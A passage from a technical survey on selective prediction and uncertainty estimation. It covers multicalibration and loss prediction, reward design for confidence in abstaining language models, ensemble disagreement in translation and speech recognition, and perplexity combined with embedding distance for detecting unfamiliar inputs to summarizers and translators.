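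If they are right, the selective loss is useful for training a classifier, and an engineer can discard the reject output afterwards. The finding does not apply to ConfidNet or to Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. Both leave the original model's answers unchanged, so any improvement over MSP must come from how they rank those answers.

### Loss prediction and multicalibration

Whether a separate predictor can improve on the classifier's own confidence depends on the errors in the classifier's probabilities. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for binary tasks, where the label y is 0 or 1 and the model predicts a probability p that y is 1.

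Any such model implies an estimate of its own loss. If the loss is the squared error (y − p)² and p is correct, the expected loss is p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues call this the self-entropy estimate and ask when a trained loss predictor can estimate the loss more accurately. They define the predictor's advantage as the mean squared error of the self-entropy estimate minus that of the predictor, with both measured against the actual loss.

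For squared error, simple algebra gives

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The last term is the part of the loss that the self-entropy estimate misses. Predicting it requires features that predict whether y − p tends to be positive or negative, so they must identify a group of inputs on which the model's probabilities are too low or too high on average. If there are no such groups, the model is multicalibrated, meaning its probabilities are right on average within many subgroups as well as overall.

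For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to every input in a set. The outcome is 1 in 60% of cases in one half of the set and in all cases in the other. The model is calibrated on the set as a whole, and its self-entropy estimate is 0.16 for every input, but the actual expected losses in the two halves are 0.28 and 0.04. A loss predictor that can tell the halves apart can learn these values. However, the same information could also be used to correct the model's probabilities to 0.6 and 1.

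Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For a class F of loss predictors,

½ · A(F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √A(F′)

where A is the largest advantage that any predictor in a class achieves and F′ is a slightly larger class. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of E[(y − p) · w(x)], with weights w(x) equal to the difference between a loss predictor and the self-entropy estimate, multiplied for squared error by 1 − 2p. A large advantage therefore reveals a multicalibration failure, and a large enough failure of this kind makes an advantage possible. The factor 1 − 2p creates a blind spot at p = 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever the label, so no loss predictor can improve on the self-entropy estimate even if the model is badly calibrated.

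They tested the connection on two tables of banking data, with six kinds of model and four kinds of loss predictor. The advantage grew with the model's worst calibration error over 13 to 15 subgroups. It was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were already well calibrated. The datasets are small. The advantage is also measured in squared error, so it does not always mean a better ranking. For example, a loss predictor can gain a large advantage by correcting a model that is equally overconfident everywhere, but the correction may leave the order of the predictions unchanged.

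The theorem helps explain why Kamath and colleagues' calibrator worked. At the same MSP of 0.6, answers on familiar and unfamiliar text were right at very different rates, which is a multicalibration failure on the test mixture. The model was underconfident on the familiar text, SQuAD, and overconfident on unfamiliar text. Correcting the two errors separately lowers the scores of answers on unfamiliar text relative to those on SQuAD, which changes the ranking of the mixture.

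The result also applies to networks with a second output that predicts the loss, as ConfidNet does in a modified form. Either the second output barely improves on the self-entropy estimate, or the classifier could be better. Gollakota and colleagues add that the second output might still help the classifier during training, which would fit Feng and colleagues' finding about SelectiveNet. A separate predictor stays useful for longer when it has information the classifier lacks, such as patient histories when the classifier uses only X-rays.

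### Language models trained to abstain

Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) apply the joint approach to language models in *SelectLLM*, which builds selective prediction into fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an existing model. They report better abstention than standard baselines on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and the medical question set MedConceptsQA, while accuracy stays high.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model writes a confidence s between 0 and 1 with each answer. A common method rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, which gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately. A more recent method subtracts (s − 1)² from the reward for a right answer and s² for a wrong one.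 This penalty is smallest on average when s equals the chance of being right, so it encourages calibration.

Luo and colleagues instead base the reward on AURC. They pool N answers to several questions and number them from the least confident (r = 1) to the most confident (r = N). An answer with rank r gets the weight

α_r = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

which is N times what an error at that rank would add to AURC. The reward is +α_r if the answer is right and −α_r if it is wrong. In a pool of ten, the most confident answer gains or loses 2.93 and the least confident one 0.10. AURC itself only counts errors, so a reward taken directly from it would treat a confident right answer and a lucky guess alike. Rewarding right answers as well gives the model a reason to raise its confidence in them.

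They report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than with either of the other rewards, both on tasks like those in training and on different ones. Oddly, though, the reward sets no level at which confidence in a probably correct answer should stop rising. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected reward of α_r(2q − 1), which increases with rank for any q above one half. The total expected reward for the pool is highest when confidence follows q, but moving a single answer to the top raises that answer's expected reward whether its chance of being right is 60% or 95%. The incentive is stronger for the 95% answer, which favours the right order.

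A lower AURC after this training may come from better answers, better ranking or both, because AURC also depends on accuracy. One way to separate these effects, suggested by Feng and colleagues' test on image networks, is to rank the trained model's answers by sequence probability as well as by the confidence it writes.

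## Ensemble disagreement in translation and speech recognition

An ensemble gives an uncertainty score without the labelled mistakes that a trained error predictor needs. An engineer trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their predictions differ. This is a practical version of El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy that uses a handful of networks instead of every rule that fits the training data. Translation and speech recognition are harder cases because each output is a whole sentence and the number of possible sentences is enormous.

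### Deep ensembles

The usual way to build an ensemble comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several copies of a network, five by default, on the full training set. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the copies' probabilities. They also tried training each copy on its own random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, but this made the results worse. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

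Averaging the networks' predictions makes them more accurate. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Averaging also lowers confidence on inputs where the networks disagree. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, the entropy of its predictions rose as they added networks. Entropy rose much more slowly for Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed very confident on some of the letters.

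### Total uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

An ensemble can be unsure for two reasons: each member may be unsure, or confident members may contradict each other. Let p̄ be the average of the members' probabilities p₁ to p_M, and let H be the entropy. Then

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

knowledge uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ H(p_m)

Knowledge uncertainty is the part of total uncertainty that comes from disagreement among ensemble members, and it is zero when all members make the same prediction. The rest, called data uncertainty, is the average entropy of the members' predictions.

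For example, suppose one ensemble member assigns two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another assigns them (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Each member's own entropy is 0.325, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.368. If both members assign (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is still 0.693, but the disagreement is 0.

If the averaged probabilities are accurate, the answer has a 50% chance of being right in both of these cases, so by Chow's argument a selective system should treat them alike. Total uncertainty should therefore be better at finding errors. Disagreement should be better at finding unfamiliar inputs, because the training data did not force the members to agree on them. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) tested both expectations on translation and speech recognition.

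### Scoring a whole sentence

Malinin and Gales trained ten English-to-German translation models, ten English-to-French translation models, and six speech recognizers. The models in each group differed only in their random seeds. All the models generate one token at a time, which allows two ways of averaging their predictions.

Suppose two ensemble members score the same two-token output. One gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging token by token gives 0.5 for each token, so the output has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging whole-sequence probabilities gives 0.09, because each member gives the output a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

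The results differ because averaging whole sequences weights each member by the probability it gave the earlier tokens, while averaging token by token weights both members equally at every step. With whole-sequence averaging, the member that gave the first token 0.9 then has nine times the weight of the other. The second token therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Multiplying this by the first token's average probability of 0.5 gives 0.09 for the sequence.

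Averaging token by token gave slightly better outputs than averaging over whole sequences, although the whole-sequence average fits the mathematical definition of sequence uncertainty better. On the harder of two audiobook test sets, the word error rate (the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the length of the correct transcript) was 11.3% with token averages, 12.6% with whole-sequence averages and 14.7% for a typical single model. Malinin and Gales suspect that token averages suit a search procedure that also chooses token by token, but they consider the reason unclear.

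### Estimating uncertainty from a few outputs

The exact entropy of an ensemble's output distribution is a sum over every possible output. With the translation models' 40,000-token vocabulary, there are about 10⁹² possible sequences of twenty tokens. Malinin and Gales therefore estimate the entropy from the outputs that the system already produces by beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial outputs at each step and ends with a short list of complete ones. Random sampling would also work in principle, but covering the good translations would take a great many samples.

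Each output in the list gets a weight that depends on its probability:

total uncertainty ≈ −Σ_b w_b · (1/L_b) · ln P(y_b)

Here P(y_b) is the ensemble's probability for output b, L_b is its length in tokens, and the weights w_b are proportional to P(y_b)^(1/T). A higher temperature T makes the weights more even. Two outputs with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 get weights of 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1, but 0.53 and 0.47 at T = 10.

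If the estimate uses only the best output, the formula for total uncertainty reduces to the average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of the ensemble's perplexity. It therefore ranks outputs in the same order as perplexity computed with averaged probabilities.

A second estimate averages the entropy of the ensemble's prediction over all positions in the output. It also depends on the probabilities of tokens that the system did not write. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.8, the entropy is 0.50 when one other token has the remaining 0.2, but 1.10 when twenty other tokens have 0.01 each.

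Disagreement is harder to estimate. The formula for knowledge uncertainty defines a quantity called mutual information, and an exact estimate of it needs separate outputs from every member. A cheaper version averages the token-level disagreement along the ensemble's own output, but it does not approach the true value however many outputs it uses. Malinin and Gales therefore propose another measure, reverse mutual information, which needs only the ensemble's outputs. For a single output it is

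(1/L) · (ln P(y) − (1/M) · Σ ln P_m(y))

where P_m(y) is the probability from member m. It is large when the members, on average, find the output much less probable than the ensemble does. In the two-token example it is 0.51 with token averages. With whole-sequence averages it is 0, because both members and the ensemble give the output a probability of 0.09, and the contradictions at the two tokens cancel out.

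### Finding bad translations and transcripts

To measure error detection, Malinin and Gales replaced outputs with correct references, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the average quality. They graded transcripts by word error rate and translations by BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. They computed PRR from the resulting curve. Because that curve counts all inputs, their figures are not comparable with those of Agnimo and colleagues.

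The table gives PRR for scores computed from the best output with token-by-token averages.

| Test data | Total, from the output's probability | Total, from token entropies | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear speech | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Audiobooks, harder speech | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Recorded meetings | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
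| News, English to German | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| News, English to French | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Total uncertainty computed from the output's own probability was the best error detector in every row. The version computed from token entropies was worse than both disagreement measures on French and worse than reverse mutual information on meetings. How a score treats the tokens the model did not choose can therefore matter more than whether it measures total uncertainty or disagreement. Malinin and Gales explain that a sentence often has several good translations, so the probability of the unused ones is mostly irrelevant to the quality of the chosen one.

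The speech recognizers were trained on audiobooks, so the meetings test them under distribution shift. The ensemble got about half of the words wrong there, yet its perplexity ranked the transcripts as well as it did on clear audiobook speech. On medical sentences translated from English to French, disagreement did almost as well as total uncertainty, with a PRR of 0.399 compared with 0.401. On news, disagreement scored 0.323 and total uncertainty 0.387. The gap was also smaller on medical sentences than on news for English to German, so disagreement may be more useful for finding errors on unfamiliar text than on familiar text.

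PRR is lower for translation partly because BLEU gives low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. An ensemble that is confident in such a translation then seems to have missed an error. Malinin and Gales suggest that human judgments would be a better, though more expensive, test.

Dividing by length was important for all of these scores. In a separate comparison, dividing the log-probability by length raised PRR from 0.31 to 0.47 for English-to-German translation and from 0.27 to 0.67 on meetings.

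The same pattern held for single words in transcripts. On clear audiobook speech, where 3.8% of tokens were wrong, the AUPR for detecting errors was 0.363 using the probability of the chosen token, 0.347 using entropy and 0.327 using mutual information. Malinin and Gales did not run this test on translations, because a correct word can look wrong if the reference puts it in a different place.

### Finding unfamiliar inputs

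For out-of-distribution detection, Malinin and Gales used the full list of outputs from beam search. This helped because the task is to judge whether the input is unusual, not whether one particular output is good. Using the full list for error detection made little difference or made results worse. The table gives AUROC for out-of-distribution detection. The ordinary inputs were clear audiobook speech for the recognizers and English news for the translator.

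| Unfamiliar input | Total, from the outputs' probabilities | Total, from token entropies | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: harder audiobooks | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Speech: meetings | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Speech: French | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English to German: audiobook transcripts | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| English to German: news with shuffled words | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
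| English to German: French sentences | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| English to German: German sentences | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Disagreement was clearly better for translation but not for speech recognition. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the input. Audio carries information about the speaker, the language and the background noise, and normally only one transcript is correct, so any kind of uncertainty is a sign that something is unusual. A translation model is often uncertain about ordinary sentences because several translations are acceptable, and knowledge uncertainty excludes that uncertainty.

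Total uncertainty was worse than guessing at detecting non-English inputs. The English-to-German models tended to copy French or German words into the output with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower for these inputs than for ordinary English. A selective system that relied on it would have accepted many French sentences as German translations. The ensemble members still disagreed enough for reverse mutual information to detect most of the non-English inputs.

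This protection is incomplete. When Malinin and Gales gave German sentences to the English-to-French ensemble, the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection was 0.68 with reverse mutual information and 0.39 with mutual information. They suspect that the copying was so strong with a largely unfamiliar language that it also affected disagreement.

They also tried simpler measures that compare the translations each member produces on its own. One scores how little the translations' wording overlaps. On French sentences its AUROC was only 0.47, and it takes more compute because every member has to produce a separate translation.

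### Would a single larger model do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that disagreement adds little to what a single, larger network provides. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p_k², which also splits into two parts:

U(p̄) = variance between members + average U of the members

For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total is 0.50, the average is 0.18 and the variance is 0.32.

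Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on new photographs of the same classes and on artificially corrupted images. As earlier studies had found, the variance between members' predictions was higher on shifted images, but individual members were also less certain. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost the same. In these tests, disagreement added very little information about the shift beyond the average member's uncertainty.

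Their other argument is that the variance equals the amount by which averaging the members' predictions lowers the Brier score, an accuracy measure based on the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. If the first class in the example is correct, the members have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. The ensemble scores 0.50, which is lower by 0.32, the same as the variance.

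Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had nearly the same overall Brier score, and found that both tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images. The per-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones, which Abe and colleagues describe as about as similar as two equally good ensembles would be. If disagreement detected something that a single network cannot, the ensemble should have improved on different images from the wider network. Neither mixing network designs nor using Monte Carlo dropout made the ensembles more robust than expected from their accuracy on ordinary data.

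Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, finds that ensemble disagreement shrinks as networks grow and suggests that a large network already acts like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than their components, so two such networks would differ little. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting a large network into sub-models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that independently trained networks barely disagree when they process graphs, such as molecules or social networks.

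Ding, Cao and Luo (2023) give a partial answer from selective prediction in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*. On six image and text datasets, they sorted the inputs by how much the ensemble's members disagreed, then used the ensemble on the half with more disagreement and a single member on the other half. The risk-coverage curve almost matched that of the full ensemble. When they swapped the halves, it almost matched that of a single member, so nearly all of the ensemble's gain came from the inputs with more disagreement.

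Their explanation is that a single network sometimes gives near-certain answers to ambiguous inputs, while an ensemble is near certain only if all its members are. For five members to average a probability of 0.99 for a class, each must give it at least 0.95. Averaging therefore keeps many ambiguous inputs out of the most confident group. But Ding and colleagues compared the ensemble with its own members, not with a larger network of similar accuracy, so their result does not refute Abe and colleagues.

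The foreign sentences in Malinin and Gales's experiment are better evidence against the objection. The translation models had low average uncertainty but high disagreement on them, a combination that Abe and colleagues did not find on shifted images. Those images still belonged to the same classes, whereas a sentence in the wrong language is a different kind of input. Malinin and Gales's comparison does not show whether a larger translation model would also copy French sentences, or copy them less confidently.

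Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple and reliable way to improve a network, since training a single model to match an ensemble is not always easy. They limit their conclusions to neural networks and exclude ensembles of simpler models, such as random forests.

### The cost of an ensemble and some cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much training, memory and computation per input as one model. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes little improvement beyond ten. Malinin and Gales found that four to six translation models, or two to three speech recognizers, gave most of the gain in output quality. An engineer can also train one network to imitate the ensemble, which is called distillation.

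Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, because each pass with different units switched off serves as another member. This saves training and memory but not computation per input. Dropout was much worse than MSP in Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet test, but better in Kamath and colleagues' question-answering experiment. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' tests on digits and house numbers, deep ensembles were more accurate than the same number of dropout passes and gave better probabilities.

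A checkpoint ensemble uses copies of the weights saved at different points in a single training run. In one version, snapshot ensembles, the learning rate repeatedly falls and then jumps back up, and the engineer saves a copy before each jump. Checkpoint ensembles avoid most of the extra training that separate networks need, but every copy still has to process each input. Because the copies come from the same run, they may make the same mistakes more often than independently trained networks would. Malinin and Gales chose independent training because earlier comparisons had found that independently trained ensembles beat other kinds while using far fewer members. Within each member, they averaged the weights of several checkpoints into one network, so the checkpoints did not give separate predictions to compare.

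Language models allow another substitute, because one model can write several different answers to the same question. Comparing their wording would count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem in three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second model.
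3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group as that group's probability. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. The entropy is 1.09 over the three wordings but 0.61 over the two meanings.

Semantic entropy is computed from one model's answers, so it measures that model's uncertainty and not whether another model would disagree. If the model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0.

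### Disagreement between different language models

Training several large language models to form an ensemble is rarely affordable, but many finished models are freely available. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compute two numbers from the similarity in meaning between answers:

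own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of all five models

Disagreement is total uncertainty minus the model's own uncertainty. Suppose one model always answers "Sydney" and the other four always answer "Canberra". The first model's own uncertainty is 0. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, its total uncertainty is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, all of it disagreement. If all five models always give the wrong answer "Sydney", both uncertainties are 0, and so is disagreement.

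They tested the method on ten tasks, including question answering, summarization and German-to-English translation, and used a larger language model to judge which answers were correct. To keep the comparison fair, they allowed ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. Total uncertainty ranked errors better than the model's own uncertainty did. Disagreement was most useful when a question had only one correct answer, as in factual questions and translation.

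Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models separated right from wrong answers best when the first model's own answers were consistent. Xue and colleagues had proposed in 2025 consulting a second model only when the first model's answers vary by an intermediate amount. If that finding holds, their rule would skip the consistent cases, where a second model helps most.

The models in an ensemble have to differ enough for their disagreement to be useful. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared two copies of the small model Qwen3-0.6B that store the same weights at different numerical precisions. On multiple-choice questions, disagreement between the copies had an AUROC of 0.684, versus 0.682 for the entropy of the main copy's answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as lowering the precision.

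Two different models can also be compared token by token. For mathematics problems, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) averages the disagreement over the 100 tokens in each solution where the models disagree most. This gave an AUROC of 0.773 on the MATH500 problem set and 0.851 on the easier GSM8K, compared with 0.718 and 0.817 for the first model's own entropy. Disagreement and entropy were often high at the same tokens, which may explain the modest gains.

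Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a comparison that needs even less computation. One model generates an answer, and a second model computes the answer's perplexity in a single pass. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. On TriviaQA, the first model's own entropy or perplexity ranked errors best in four of the eight model pairs they list. They report that semantic entropy can achieve a higher AUROC than their score but needs ten to a hundred times as much computation.

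The second model was often better at the task, which raises Abe and colleagues' objection again. In the MMLU pair with the largest listed gain, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90 when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B's answers. Qwen got 72% of the questions right and OLMo 56%, so an engineer who can run both might do better to let Qwen answer. Across all the MMLU pairs, however, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation between the accuracy gap and the AUROC, which they take as a sign that the difference between the models matters more than the second model's greater ability.

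## Combining perplexity and embedding distance: summaries and translations of unfamiliar text

Ensembles and second models add computation to every output. With almost no extra computation, a single language model can provide both the perplexity of the text it writes and the distance of its embeddings from those of its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) combines these two scores to decide which summaries and translations to withhold when the input comes from an unfamiliar source.

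### Relative distance for generated text

Their models are transformers with two parts. An encoder reads the input and computes a vector for each token, and a decoder writes the output and computes a vector for each token it writes. The distance score takes four steps:

1. Average the encoder's last-layer vectors to get an input embedding, and the decoder's last-layer vectors to get an output embedding.
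2. Fit one Gaussian to the input embeddings of the training texts and another to the output embeddings of their reference summaries or translations.
3. Fit a second pair of Gaussians to a broad sample of web text, the background.
4. For a new text, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to the training Gaussian and subtract the squared distance to the background Gaussian.

This gives one relative distance for the input and one for the output. A high value means the text resembles general web text more than it resembles the training data.

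Ren, Fort and colleagues had used the same subtraction for image classifiers, with a background Gaussian fitted to the training data without its labels. A summarizer has no classes, so that background would be identical to the training Gaussian and the difference would always be zero. The background therefore has to come from other data, in this case web pages. These have no reference summaries, so the output background is fitted to summaries the model writes for them. Ren and colleagues see this as an advantage because a model's outputs on unfamiliar text may have more defects and so contrast more with good reference summaries.

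They tested two models. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarizer, on BBC articles with short, mostly one-sentence summaries, and trained a smaller English-French translator on data from a 2015 translation workshop.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar source

The table gives the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection when the summarizer receives texts from five other sources.

| Source | Perplexity | Input relative distance | Output distance | Output relative distance |
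|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations (ForumSum) | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues (SAMSum) | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

The perplexity figure for CNN and Daily Mail is below 0.5, so the summarizer was usually more confident on these articles than on the BBC articles it was trained for. But its summaries of them were sometimes useless. A common failure was to write "All images are copyrighted", as it did for an article about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police.

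Averaging perplexity over ten Monte Carlo dropout passes did not solve the problem, raising the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail only to 0.497. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* that scores based on embedding density often beat deep ensembles at out-of-distribution detection. The evidence on ensembles is more mixed for selective generation. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested probabilistic methods on three summarization benchmarks in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*. The methods generally helped a system withhold poor summaries, but deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had notable failure patterns.

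For the translator, the input relative distance had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of nine test sets, which included medical texts, software manuals, film subtitles and the Koran. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66.

The ninth set was legal text, and every score failed on it. The best, plain input distance, reached 0.511, barely better than guessing, and the input relative distance reached only 0.389. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in a sample of the legal texts also occurred in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source itself. Short phrases also overlapped with the training data more than in any other unfamiliar set. They conclude that legal text is close to the training data on the surface, which may be why no score detected it.

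This failure would have done no harm in selective generation, because a system that rejected legal text as unfamiliar would have discarded its best translations. The legal translations averaged 0.781 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences.

### From recognizing sources to predicting quality

To measure quality, Ren and colleagues took 100 summaries from each of four sources and had three paid raters grade each one from 1 to 5. They used the median grade. They then compared the order of the grades with the order of each score, using Kendall's tau:

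τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, a tau of 0.256 means the score puts 63% of pairs in the right order. Ren and colleagues reverse the sign of perplexity and distance, so a positive tau always means the score is useful.

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Dialogues | Average of the four | All 400 together |
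|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.148 | 0.300 |
| Input relative distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.336 |
| Output relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.190 | 0.385 |
| Rank sum of perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.415 |
| Regression on perplexity and both distances | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.264 | 0.422 |

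Perplexity gets worse at ranking summaries as the source becomes less familiar, while output distance gets better. But the figures for single sources are rough. With 100 summaries, a score unrelated to quality would produce tau values with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so neither perplexity on the dialogues nor output distance on the BBC articles is clearly better than chance.

The last two rows combine the scores. Perplexity and distance have different scales, so the rank sum first converts each to a percentile. If a summary's perplexity is higher than that of 30% of the summaries and its distance is higher than that of 90%, its combined score is 30 + 90 = 120. A summary at the 60th and 40th percentiles gets 100, so the system withholds the first one sooner. The rank sum requires no quality labels, but a summary's score depends on the other texts in the list, so it can change when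 the mix of sources changes.

The regression learns a weight for each score from a random tenth of the data. Its training target is BLEURT for translations and ROUGE-1 for summaries. Both are automatic quality measures, and ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference. The tenth comes from all the sources, so it includes labelled examples of the unfamiliar text, as the training data for Kamath and colleagues' calibrator did. The regression still does hardly better than the rank sum on summaries, and slightly worse on translations (0.352 against 0.361 on all sources together).

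### How much of the gain comes from telling sources apart?

Tau on all the summaries together measures both how well a score ranks summaries from the same source and how well it recognizes which source a summary comes from and ranks good sources above bad ones. The 400 summaries form 79,800 pairs, and 60,000 of these pair summaries from different sources, so three quarters of the pooled result depends on comparisons between sources.

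Input distance has an average tau of only 0.033 within a source, so it is almost useless for choosing between two summaries of BBC articles. Its tau on all the data is 0.336 because it helps distinguish between sources, and summary quality differs greatly from one source to another. On a scale where the top grade is 1, the average human rating was 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for the dialogues.

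The rank sum's average tau within a source is 0.103 higher than perplexity's, and its pooled tau is 0.115 higher. If we ignore ties and weight within-source and between-source pairs by their number, about a fifth of the pooled gain comes from better ranking within sources and the rest from better ranking between them.

For translation, the whole gain comes from telling sources apart. Adding the input distance to perplexity raised tau from 0.286 to 0.361 when all ten test sets were pooled, but the average tau within a set barely changed (0.300 before and 0.299 after). On some sets tau fell, from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran and from 0.225 to 0.154 on software texts.

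The value of this gain depends on the application. A public summarization service that receives news, forum posts and chats benefits from refusing the chats. A newspaper that summarizes only its own articles would get just the improvement within one source, and a translation agency that handles only software manuals would do better with perplexity alone. The size of the pooled gain also depends on the mix of sources in the test set, which contained equal numbers of texts from each.

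The comparison with scores that need more computation also depends on whether the correlation is measured on all the data or averaged within each test set or source. COMET, a separate neural network trained on human ratings of translations, had a tau of 0.336 on all the data, below the rank sum's 0.361, but its average within a test set was higher (0.325 against 0.299). For summaries, Ren and colleagues used a model that predicts whether the article implies the summary. It scored lower than the rank sum on all the data (0.381 against 0.415) but equalled it on average within a source.

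Recognizing unfamiliar sources more accurately does not always help predict output quality either. Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to separate training embeddings from background embeddings. Applied to outputs, it detected CNN and Daily Mail articles as out-of-distribution better than relative distance did, with an AUROC of 0.989, but its tau with human ratings was only 0.213, compared with 0.385 for relative distance. The regression gave non-BBC news articles about the same scores as the dialogues, although the summaries of the news articles were much better. Relative distance placed these articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues.

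### Quality at each rate of abstention

Tau weights all pairs equally, but a user mostly wants to know how good the remaining outputs are after the system withholds some. Ren and colleagues therefore plot a quality-abstention curve, which is a risk-coverage curve with average quality in place of risk and the share of outputs withheld in place of coverage.

The combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate, for both summaries and translations. For summaries, output distance alone also beat perplexity at almost every rate. The rank sum removed the Reddit stories and dialogues first, and removed almost no news articles until it had withheld 30% of all summaries.

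For translations, distance beat perplexity only at abstention rates above 65%. A system that had to translate half of its sentences and could use only one of the two measures would do better with perplexity. This may be because distance is poor at picking out bad translations within a single test set, where its average tau was 0.066, so at low abstention rates it discards many good sentences along with the bad ones. At high rates, it should keep mostly legal text and sentences from the training source, and the legal translations were the best of all.

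### One Gaussian for text with several clusters

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object in *RAINPROOF* that a single Gaussian is a poor model of text embeddings. A classifier's embeddings can be modeled with one Gaussian per class, but a translation model's training data has no classes, even though its embeddings may form several clusters. They saw separate clusters when they plotted the encoder embeddings of translation models along the two main directions of variation.

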